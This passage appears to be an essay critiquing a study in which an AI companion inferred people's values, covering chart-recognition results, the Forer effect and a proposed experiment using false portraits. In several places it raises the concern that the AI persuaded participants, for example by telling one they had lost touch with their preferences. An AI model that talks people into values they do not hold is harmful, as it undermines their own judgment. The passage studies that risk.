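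In an interview, participants saw two unlabelled charts, one based on their own answers and the other on the AI's, and chose the one that better represented their values. Fifteen chose their own chart and five chose the AI's. If everyone had guessed, there would have been only about a 2 per cent chance of five or fewer choosing the AI's, so people probably could recognise their own answers to some extent. The AI's answers were within one point of people's own, on a six-point scale, 63.6 per cent of the time. If both had answered at random, their answers would have been that close 44 per cent of the time.

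Some of the five gave reasons that suggest the AI had corrected a mistake. One woman realised that she had misread several questions that the AI had interpreted correctly. Another, a Korean woman, said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle, and that she might be more opinionated if she took the survey again. In both cases the AI seems to have corrected the survey answers more than the woman's knowledge of herself. Misreading a question is weak evidence that someone doesn't know her own values. The second woman's explanation may be right about her, but a program that adjusted every Korean user's answers on this basis could easily be unjust to some of them.

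The AI may also have influenced what participants chose. They did not see its reasons until after they had chosen, so those reasons could not have affected the choice. But they had already spent a month talking to Day, which told one participant that they had lost touch with their own preferences. Earlier in the same interview, participants had also explored an AI-made map of their conversations and rated answers that the AI had written on their behalf. Hiding the labels on the charts could not remove any influence these earlier experiences had.

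People may also accept a portrait of their values because it is vague or flattering. In the 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch but told each of them it was individual, and they rated it as highly accurate. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) discusses this effect in people who use language models. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their own investing behaviour, which supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and a personality test. People generally found the predictions convincing, but those who received negative ones rated their validity 1.19 points lower on a seven-point scale. A portrait of someone's values could therefore seem right partly because it is pleasant.

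Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that some participants changed their view of themselves on the spot when they read an AI's reasons for how it had rated their values. One man had given the security of his country five out of six. The AI gave it two because he had never mentioned it, and he then agreed that he didn't really think about it. He may have noticed that he had given his first answer out of duty. But people seldom discuss national security with a chatbot friend, so his silence was weak evidence. The AI also inferred from another man's cheap kebab that he did not care about wealth, and he thought this inference was forced. The paper raises the concern that an AI could talk people into positions they don't hold.

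A better experiment would build the portraits from diaries people had already written, so no chatbot could influence them beforehand. Everyone would answer the survey twice before seeing anything, to show how much their answers vary anyway. Researchers would then randomly assign people to three groups and ask them to answer again.

| What people see before answering again | If the AI has found real errors | If the AI is only persuading people |
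|---|---|---|
| A clearer survey and no portrait | They move towards a portrait they haven't seen, if they had misread questions | They don't move towards it |
| Their own portrait, with reasons | They move towards it | They move towards it |
| A false portrait, with equally fluent reasons | They mostly reject it | They move towards it about as far |

The false portrait would have to be as flattering as the real one and equally far from the person's first answers, and the AI would have to draw its reasons for both from the same diary. If answers moved 0.6 points towards the real portraits and 0.5 towards the false ones, only the difference of 0.1 would be evidence that the real portraits contained something true about the people they described. The researchers could ask again several months later and see whether people acted on their revised values when doing so meant giving something up.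 This would show whether the change lasted, but people can also live by a view of themselves that someone has talked them into. Before the study ended, the researchers would need to tell people which portraits were false.
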